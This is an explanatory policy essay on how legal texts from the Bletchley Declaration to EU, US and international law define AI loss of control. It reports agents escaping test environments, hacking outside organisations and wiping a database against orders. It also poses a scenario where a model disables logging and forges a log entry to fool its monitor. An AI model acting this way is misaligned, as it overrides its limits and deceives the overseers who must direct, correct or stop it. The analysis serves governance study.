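The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks might come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ..." in "frontier" AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Misuse covers harm that somebody intends, such as when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, while issues of control cover harm that nobody intends.

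The phrase links control to alignment with the words "relating to", which don't specify how the two are related. Misalignment might cause a loss of control, amount to one or only make one more likely. The unsupervised agent that placed four hundred orders a night fits the phrase badly, because nobody was controlling it but alignment wasn't the problem. The phrase also doesn't specify whose "human intent" counts.

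Before the summit, the British government's paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks for discussion. The declaration refers only to "issues of control", which commits its supporters to less, since an issue can fall well short of a loss. A text that both the United States and China had to accept would tend towards milder wording, although the declaration gives no reasons for it. The *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warned that key aspects of AI alignment "remain under-defined".

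The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Recital 110, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, repeats fourteen consecutive words of the declaration, from "potential" to "intent".

| | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How it introduces the phrase | Substantial risks "may arise" | "International approaches" have identified a "need to pay attention" |
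| AI concerned | Frontier AI | General-purpose AI models |
| Other risks nearby | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias, disinformation, chain reactions |
| Legal force | None; a political statement | Not binding alone, but guides the reading of binding articles |

An exact match of that length leaves no real doubt that somebody copied the wording. The EU had taken part in the summit, and its negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act about five weeks later, on 9 December 2023. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows that the recital credits "international approaches" without naming them, but one is clearly the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The rest of the recital's list of risks follows the code's almost item by item, down to a chain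 reaction that might affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Where the G7 code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery", the recital has the ungrammatical "the ways in vulnerability discovery", perhaps because an editor recast the clause and deleted one word too many.

The drafters therefore seem to have combined two recent diplomatic texts and put the Bletchley phrase first. The recital does not show who proposed this or whether anyone discussed what the phrase meant.

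Recitals cannot create duties, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. Article 55 obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Article 3 defines these broadly to include risks with a significant impact on public safety or on society as a whole, so loss of control would probably have qualified even without the Bletchley wording. Because of the recital, the people who wrote the detailed rules did not have to argue that it qualified.

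### How the Code of Practice turned the phrase into duties

Those rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with its own definition of loss of control. Every company that signs must address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The appendix that lists these risks documents the Code's link to Bletchley by citing recital 110 and "international approaches".

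The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A separate sentence lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal. This is a clear improvement on the Bletchley Declaration because it separates loss of control from misalignment, which is one possible cause. The definition also covers much of what AI researchers call corrigibility, without using the word.

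It still leaves lawyers to decide whether control is lost when people lose any one of the three abilities or only when they lose all three. Suppose a company can shut its model down but can no longer change the model's goals by retraining it. The company has lost control under the first reading but not under the second. The first reading suits the Code's purpose better, since a company that can only shut its model down may be reluctant to do so while customers depend on it.

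A second appendix lists ten "propensities", or tendencies, that companies should consider as possible sources of risk. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness". A lawless model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. An AI model is not a legal person and has no such duties, so the Code uses an imaginary human for comparison. If a sales agent lies to a buyer about a car's accident record because the dealer told it to, its behaviour matches the dealer's intent, but a human salesman who did the same would be committing fraud. The agent would be aligned with its user and lawless. (Advocates of law-following AI want developers to build systems that refuse such orders.)

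The Code treats the tendencies on its list as things to look for and weigh, and no part of it bans a misaligned or lawless model. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out the procedure. A company must develop scenarios of how people might lose control of its model, then test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The tests must minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Independent outsiders must normally test it too. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

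The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For loss of control, it must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also consider the model's tendencies, but it doesn't have to. Two models that are equally able to evade oversight could therefore fall into the same tier even if only one has ever tried to. One argument for this arrangement is that testers can measure what a model is able to do more easily than what it would do. But the Bletchley phrase concerned alignment, and the tiers that companies must use instead mainly measure capability.

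"Human intent" also acquired a more definite meaning. Before selling a model, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the model's specification: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. An official can compare the model's behaviour with this document far more easily than with the intent of humanity. However, the document states the company's intent, and the Code does not make the AI Office responsible for approving it.

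The security rules resemble work in the field of AI control. Companies must protect their models against "insider threats", a term that normally refers to disgruntled employees and spies. The Code's definition also includes AI models, with a model stealing itself as an example.

### What the European Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and signing doesn't prove compliance. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission may demand information, get access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.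 It may also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step and reported that most of the relevant companies had signed the Code.

The AI Office soon went beyond dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies that it was high time to "get their advanced models under control". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) also quotes his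 reminder that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Regnier was using "control" in its everyday sense, but his remark fits the Code's definition well enough. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has stopped following its operators' directions, even if they can still switch it off once they notice.

In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

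The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them as a test of whether it applies to models that escape while their developers are testing them. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 110 does state that systemic risks can arise along a model's "entire lifecycle", and companies that sign the Code promise to assess risks during development too. But a recital cannot override the Act's articles, and companies cannot extend its scope by making voluntary promises. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest during development and testing, when a developer is most likely to discover that it can't control a new model.

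### The American texts

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, so its wording cannot have come from the published declaration. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by how well they could perform dangerous tasks, including enabling "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. The declaration referred to a mismatch with human intent, whereas the order treated escape from control as a skill, like designing a pathogen. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. Until officials settled the technical criteria, whether a developer had to report depended on how much computing power it used in training. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

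California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses control in several places, each with its own threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight.

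SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control, which the law does not define, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law is more specific about deception by a model, which can count even if nobody is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

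New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The failure of a technical control could also have required a report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, although developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

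The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the widest definition of the group. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals they did not intend or subverts oversight or shutdown. Most of these are failures of alignment, and none has to cause injury to count, so the bill is closer in meaning to the Bletchley phrase than any other American text, though it doesn't use the words. Read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment.

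### The federal bills of late 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". That wording is Politico's and may not be the bill's.

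Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as California's SB 53 but makes a significant addition, the word "imminent". SB 53 requires a developer to plan for any catastrophic risk that is foreseeable and material. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that had fooled its monitors for months unless disaster was also close. The comparison is not entirely fair, since SB 53 gives California no power to block any model, and legislators usually set a higher bar for a ban than for a disclosure rule. Still, control is hardest to recover after a system has escaped it, so a ban may no longer be useful by the time the risk is imminent.

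The draft relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill already before Congress. He thought it would arguably make it harder than under present law to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported similar complaints from safety advocates, who objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove the imminent risk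 to a court. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated openly since June. It conceded that one passage, on overriding state laws, was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but made no such concession about the imminence test.

The table shows what must happen under each text before a developer has to act or the government may step in.

| Text | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
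|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability and estimated risk before release; incidents and near misses afterwards | Voluntary means of meeting duties that the Commission can enforce |
| Executive Order 14110 | Capability, with computing power as a stand-in | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 (reports) | Injury, or deception that shows a greater catastrophic risk | In force |
| RAISE Act (reports) | Close to California's after amendment | In force from January 2027 |
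| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Plan to deploy a model above a set size | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Under revision |

A bad tendency alone is not enough under any of them. If a developer learns from a private test that its model tends to try to escape but probably couldn't succeed, it would have to document this under the EU Code but might not have to report it in California.

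### One deception under three texts

Imagine a company uses its latest model, which is also on sale in Europe and California, to write software in-house. A separate program reads the model's activity logs and blocks forbidden shortcuts. One night the model switches off the logging for forty minutes, takes a forbidden shortcut and adds a false log entry about a server restart. An engineer discovers this eight days later. No data has leaked and nobody is hurt.

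Under the EU Code, this is probably not a "serious incident". The AI Act reserves that term for events such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. That deadline would clearly apply if the model had copied its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but the case for applying it to a gap in an internal log is weaker.

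The episode may still be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. That depends on what else the model could have done in those forty minutes. It could have caused serious harm if it had access to the company's customer database, but probably not if it only had access to a single folder of test code. The Code lists near misses among its examples of reasons to update a model's safety report. The company must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think that the incident has materially undermined its argument that the risk is acceptable, which it has if that argument relied on the monitoring program. The company must then repeat the assessment, complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

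It is also unclear whether the model deceived anyone in the Code's sense. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. One false log entry may not be systematic, though the glossary lists evading oversight as an example of deception. The company would be unwise to rely on this point, because a near miss doesn't have to involve deception.

SB 53 has a clause that describes the episode almost exactly. The model used deception against its developer to subvert monitoring, and it did so during ordinary work, outside any test. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's lawyer would point out that skipping a few software tests is far less serious than causing fifty deaths. A safety researcher would answer that the company had called the model safe because a monitor was watching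 it, and that the model has now shown it can hide its actions from the monitor and will do so for a trivial reason. The researcher has the better argument about risk, but the company first decides whether to report the incident, and if it doesn't, outsiders may never hear of it. If it does report, it has 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to file a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

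The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would classify the same event most clearly. The model broke its operators' rules and subverted oversight, which makes this a loss-of-control scenario, and hiding its conduct would probably also count as "scheming", which the bill defines separately. But the bill would do the least about this failure because it relies mainly on testing before deployment. The classification would matter most when federal testers examined the company's next model.

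### Are the terms too vague to enforce?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has complained that policymakers must act without a "shared understanding of what 'loss of control' concretely denotes". Its researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) named SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU Code as texts that deal with the subject. The complaint applies least to the Code, which defines the term reasonably well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines it so broadly that it covers almost any software that doesn't follow instructions, and SB 53 uses it without defining it. A California court would probably have to give the words their ordinary meaning, which might cover both an engineer who can no longer stop a system and a manager who has stopped checking on it.

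The Code's drafters partly answered this question in the text. When in doubt, companies and officials should interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm would be. They should also favour readings that help reduce systemic risk, because AI develops too quickly for a fixed text to keep up. Under this guidance, a company should not look for loopholes in the word "systematically". The guidance helps less when two people disagree in good faith about the probability of harm, as the lawyer and the safety researcher did.

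The drafters could also point to a precise rule in the AI Act, a numerical threshold that was going out of date faster than any of the wording. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs observed that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act was passed, but that hundreds might within a few years. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to update the threshold. They also recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

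The chairs also worried about whether there would be enough capable officials to apply vague duties, and they wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

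Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. It does not have to review the term "loss of control."

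## Attempts to define loss of control for governments

The governments that met at Bletchley Park left "issues of control" undefined, but Yoshua Bengio's report on AI risks, which they commissioned, defined loss of control. Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. Few definitions in AI policy have had such broad backing, but the report's next edition changed this one about a year later.

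### Outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described loss of control as a hypothetical scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Because of the word "anyone's", the definition of loss of control does not apply when a junta uses an obedient AI system to spy on a whole population. The people have lost much of their control over their own lives, but the junta controls the system.

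Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. It may do this because it is misaligned or because somebody told it to. One person could order a capable enough system to resist all interference and ignore every later request. In the passive form, people lose control without any system resisting them. A benefits office might let AI decide claims so quickly, and on such complicated grounds, that officials cannot meaningfully check the decisions. Officials might also be able to check them but stop doing so because they trust the system. Competition makes passive loss of control more likely, because an organisation that delegates less than its rivals may fall behind.

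Bengio's 2025 report concentrated on active loss of control, which researchers discuss more, and acknowledged that few had studied the passive form. It also noted that losing control need not be catastrophic. For example, computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) replaced the 2025 wording, "no clear path" to regaining control, with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now depends on how difficult or expensive recovery would be, rather than on whether people know how to achieve it. Suppose a government can stop a runaway system only by switching off every data centre in the country for a month. This clearly counts as loss of control under the 2026 wording, but was doubtful under the 2025 wording because the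 government has a clear path, though a ruinous one. Now suppose nobody knows how to stop a system until a technician finds a cheap fix the next morning. Under the 2025 wording, people had lost control overnight. Under the 2026 wording they had not, even though they thought so, because a cheap fix was available all along.

The 2026 edition also moved passive loss of control to a footnote, which points to a separate section on human autonomy. It added the deployment environment as a third factor, alongside a system's capabilities and its tendency to use them harmfully. For example, an agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

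*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopted the new definition to limit the term to catastrophic or existential risks, which need a different kind of response. But the definition's wording would also cover a program that is as hard to eradicate as a computer virus and no more harmful.

### Grading the damage

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) had already pointed out that the phrase "no clear path" left it uncertain whether a very costly recovery counted as a clear path. Charlotte Stix also helped write the 2026 edition, so this criticism may well have prompted the new wording.

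Her team at Apollo Research worried that officials without a workable definition would raise false alarms over small mishaps or miss early warnings of large ones. The team could not borrow a definition from other industries, because they use the term for different things. In road safety, loss of control can mean a skid, in aviation an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in some American defence documents an enemy getting hold of a weapon. The team therefore turned to scenarios described in writing about AI. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage.

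They proposed grading these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compared to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. This gave them three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing.
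- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The line between the first two comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues converted damage into a score from 0 to 100:

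score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An accident costing $1 million scores 41, and human extinction scores 100. The national threshold is 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Eight of the scenarios fell into the bounded category and four into the strict one.

Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on a single diagonal line, and the graph effectively has one dimension. They argued that severity and persistence were roughly equivalent for these 12 cases, but the graph cannot represent a harmless program that nobody can delete, which is extremely persistent but hardly severe at all.

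They also inferred that "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold, partly because no concrete scenario fell below it. This is weak evidence, since people who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones. Their legal argument is better. The EU Code's phrase about losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model literally covers the wiped database, but the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

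The playbook's advice does not depend on the graph. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make a system dangerous, so the playbook suggests that governments and companies start with limits they can already set on where people deploy a system, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. These limits would also help with ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if researchers solve alignment.

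### Gradual disempowerment

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain. Jan Kulveit and others address it in a 2025 paper, where they argue that humanity could lose control of its civilisation through many small changes, without any AI system seizing power. People would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in a phrase Chin and colleagues quote from the paper.

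Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, for instance, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, these incentives weaken, and each institution can drift away from what people want. Ordinary business decisions can contribute to this, such as a company replacing its accountants with cheaper software, which may do exactly what the company asks. Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" for the fit between whole institutions and human preferences, so a society could become misaligned even if every AI system in it were aligned with its user.

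Governments would find gradual loss of control hard to write into an incident law because there may be no incident. Stix and colleagues called loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may not be able to tell when it happened. Expert documents now differ on whether to include the gradual kind in loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and cites Kulveit's paper for the possibility that AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers similar worries mainly under human autonomy.

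### Control over what people care about

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on AI rarely define control. Bengio's 2025 report does define it, but as control over an AI system, which Chin and colleagues think is only a means to an end. People mostly want control over outcomes, such as whether they eat, and controlling a particular AI system may or may not give them that.

Chin and colleagues set out four conditions for being in control. These include having attainable goals and a reliable way of achieving them. A lottery winner wasn't in control, because buying a ticket isn't a reliable way to win. Their definition also rules out goals that are a foregone conclusion, so someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, even though it happens as they wish.

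A hypothetical supermarket company feeds a city through sixty shops. Its AI agents forecast demand, order from farms and schedule the lorries. The company aims to keep affordable food on the shelves.

**Setting and resetting goals.** Suppose a flood closes the port, and the managers want to stop buying whatever is cheapest and get bread, milk and rice to every shop. If the ordering software can only minimise cost and its supplier needs three months to rebuild it, the managers have lost some control, even though they know what they want. Chin and colleagues call this a problem of "corrigibility". That stretches the word, because the software is slow and expensive to change but does not resist correction.

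For a control loop to work, the company must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. Its software counts crates as they enter and leave the warehouse. One night a refrigerator fails and 9,000 litres of milk turn sour, but the crates are still there, so the software orders no more. That decision would have been sensible if the crates had still held usable milk. The loop could also fail at the last step, for example if fresh milk arrived after the shops had closed.

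**Requisite variety.** The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. When a big supplier let the company down, its dispatchers used to ring forty small farms. The company has since dismissed the dispatchers, and its software can order only from three suppliers with electronic contracts. The company may also have capacity that it cannot use. If it owns enough refrigerated lorries but a software rule confines each one to its own district, it has enough "intrinsic" variety but too little "effective" variety.

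This can happen to real companies. The payments firm Klarna reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it cut its workforce. Service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire people.

**Goal alignment** requires the goals of the parts to fit together well enough to serve the whole. One of the supermarket's agents scores well for buying cheaply, so it places huge orders with a distant supplier. Another scores well for reducing waste, so it cancels any order that might spoil on the way. Both agents meet their targets, but the shelves empty. The company could add rules to stop the agents working against each other, but each rule may also prevent a response that the company will need in the next flood, so alignment often has to be traded off against variety.

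None of these agents deceives anyone or resists shutdown. The managers could switch them all off in a minute, but the lorries would stop too. The managers would have complete control of the software but almost no control of the food supply, and testing only the off switch would not show this.

Whether the city has lost control depends on whose goals are at stake. If one company's AI fails, the company has a problem, but residents can still get dinner if they can walk to a rival's shop. If every chain rents the same AI model, they may all fail together. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of the use of language models that businesses connect to their own software.

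### Does the wide definition still mean anything?

Under this definition, people were losing control long before AI systems existed. For example, the captain of the Titanic lost control, and a deadlocked parliament loses some control until its members agree. Chin and colleagues accept this consequence and consider it one of their more interesting results. People can also lose control without AI gaining it, because AI can disrupt something they depend on.

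The table applies five definitions to the wiped database, a harmless program that nobody can delete, and the supermarket.

| Definition | Wiped database | Program nobody can delete | Empty shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 | No, control is easy to regain | Yes | Perhaps, as a passive case |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | No, since passive cases belong elsewhere |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | No, managers can still direct or stop the software |
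| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | No, too little damage | Probably only above $1.4 billion in damage |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the company | Only if it frustrates somebody's goals | Yes, for the company |

Chin's definition is useful for planning. A food ministry could check each supermarket chain against the four conditions and ask whether its staff could still organise deliveries by telephone. Chin and colleagues also recommend precautions that are sensible whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Organisations would "promote" AI systems in small, reversible steps, demote any that perform worse than what they replaced, and have a fallback plan in case they have to stop using a system.

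The same definition would be a poor trigger for emergency powers or compulsory incident reports, because it would cover faults as minor as a broken thermostat. A legislator could add a threshold for damage, as Stix and colleagues did, but whether an incident qualified would then depend mostly on that threshold.

Chin and colleagues' definition obscures, but does not refute, Bostrom and Bengio's concern that an AI system might actively prevent people from recovering control. Floodwater does not adapt to repair plans and sour milk does not evade inspection, but a capable, misaligned system might do the equivalent of both, so methods that work after ordinary failures could fail against it. Chin and colleagues describe the extreme case as one in which AI adds more variety to the environment than any human system can handle. This puts it on the same scale as a court swamped with fake evidence,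 although fake evidence does not interfere with the court's attempts to recover, such as hiring more clerks. To preserve this difference when using the definition, a government would have to ask whether the cause of a failure is likely to resist the repair.

### Did people ever have control, and should they?

Some critics reject the phrase "loss of control". Lee (2021), whom Chin and colleagues cite, argues that people cannot lose control because they never had it. This is a good objection to the idea of absolute control, which Chin and colleagues also think nobody has, but partial control can still shrink. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and he loses some of that control if the dog runs away.

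Lee's objection is harder to answer when humanity is said to have lost control. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. They grant that it has implicit goals that emerge from culture and markets, but it is difficult to establish when humanity has failed to achieve such a goal. Bengio's 2025 definition largely avoids the problem because it requires only that no person, company or government can control a given AI system, so nobody has to prove that humanity was ever in control.

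The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) asks whether control is always good. According to Chin and colleagues, he distinguishes self-control, which is usually good, from control over others, which can be wrong, as in slavery. Some forms of control over AI systems might therefore be wrong too. Vacek (2023) replies that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is still desirable. Chin and colleagues can stay out of this dispute because, on their definition, people may keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. But their definition is also neutral about people's goals, so a government that uses AI to silence its critics may count as in control even though it harms its citizens.

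Doubts like Nyholm's could increase the risk of losing control. Bengio and colleagues warn that as people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. If a system then escaped everyone's control, that would meet the official definition of loss of control, even if the people who released it saw it as a liberation.

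## From the control problem to a duty on states under international law

A government can adopt a definition of loss of control without promising to prevent it. Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that every government already has a duty to act, even if it never signs a treaty on AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published in the Michigan Journal of International Law, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive this duty from rules that states and courts developed for pollution, dangerous chemicals and unlawful killing. They borrow from AI research, and their footnotes cite Bostrom on the control problem and Russell, among others, on alignment.

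### From an uncertain risk to a duty

Druzin and colleagues start from the modest claim that the chance of AI causing human extinction is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But scientists disagree about whether the threat of extinction exists at all, so Druzin and colleagues have to show that governments must act despite this disagreement.

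The argument relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a government should not delay preventing serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. A year earlier, Vanuatu's ambassador had told climate negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues make much the same argument about AI. They think later treaties and rulings have extended the principle to public health and risky technologies. They also think it is now a general principle of international law, which binds states even without a treaty on the particular risk.

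Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle demands. Some think it only permits caution, which would help a state defend restrictions on AI in a trade dispute, while others think it requires states to act. Some would also reverse the burden of proof, so that a company had to show its product was safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must act. They also find it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, but admit that this reading does not have enough international support.

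The article connects precaution to the right to life because that right has its own courts and monitoring bodies, and a duty is of little use if no court can hear a case about it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads it as also requiring governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. These threats don't have to come from a person; the committee's examples include disease and environmental damage, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. Druzin and colleagues would extend it to "a misaligned rogue AI system". Human rights law places no direct duties on companies, but a state must regulate those that endanger life. For AI, this could mean licensing and supervising developers, and prosecuting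 those responsible if a system kills people.

"Control" also has its older legal sense here. A state must prevent harm from activities on its territory or otherwise under its authority or effective control. This duty depends on the state's power over the company, even if no one has power over the company's AI. In the Nicaragua case, the United States benefited from its lack of control over the contras. A government whose companies had built an uncontrollable AI system could not use the same defense, because the lack of control would be the danger it should have prevented. Its position would be closer to that of Serbia, which violated its duty to prevent genocide by not using the influence it had. The state would not have to guarantee success, but it would have to exercise due diligence, which roughly means making a serious effort with the means it has.

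### A badly specified goal

Druzin and colleagues complain that people often confuse the control problem with the alignment problem, and they discuss the two separately. They define both much as AI researchers do, and allow that an aligned system may serve the goals of developers, policymakers or others.

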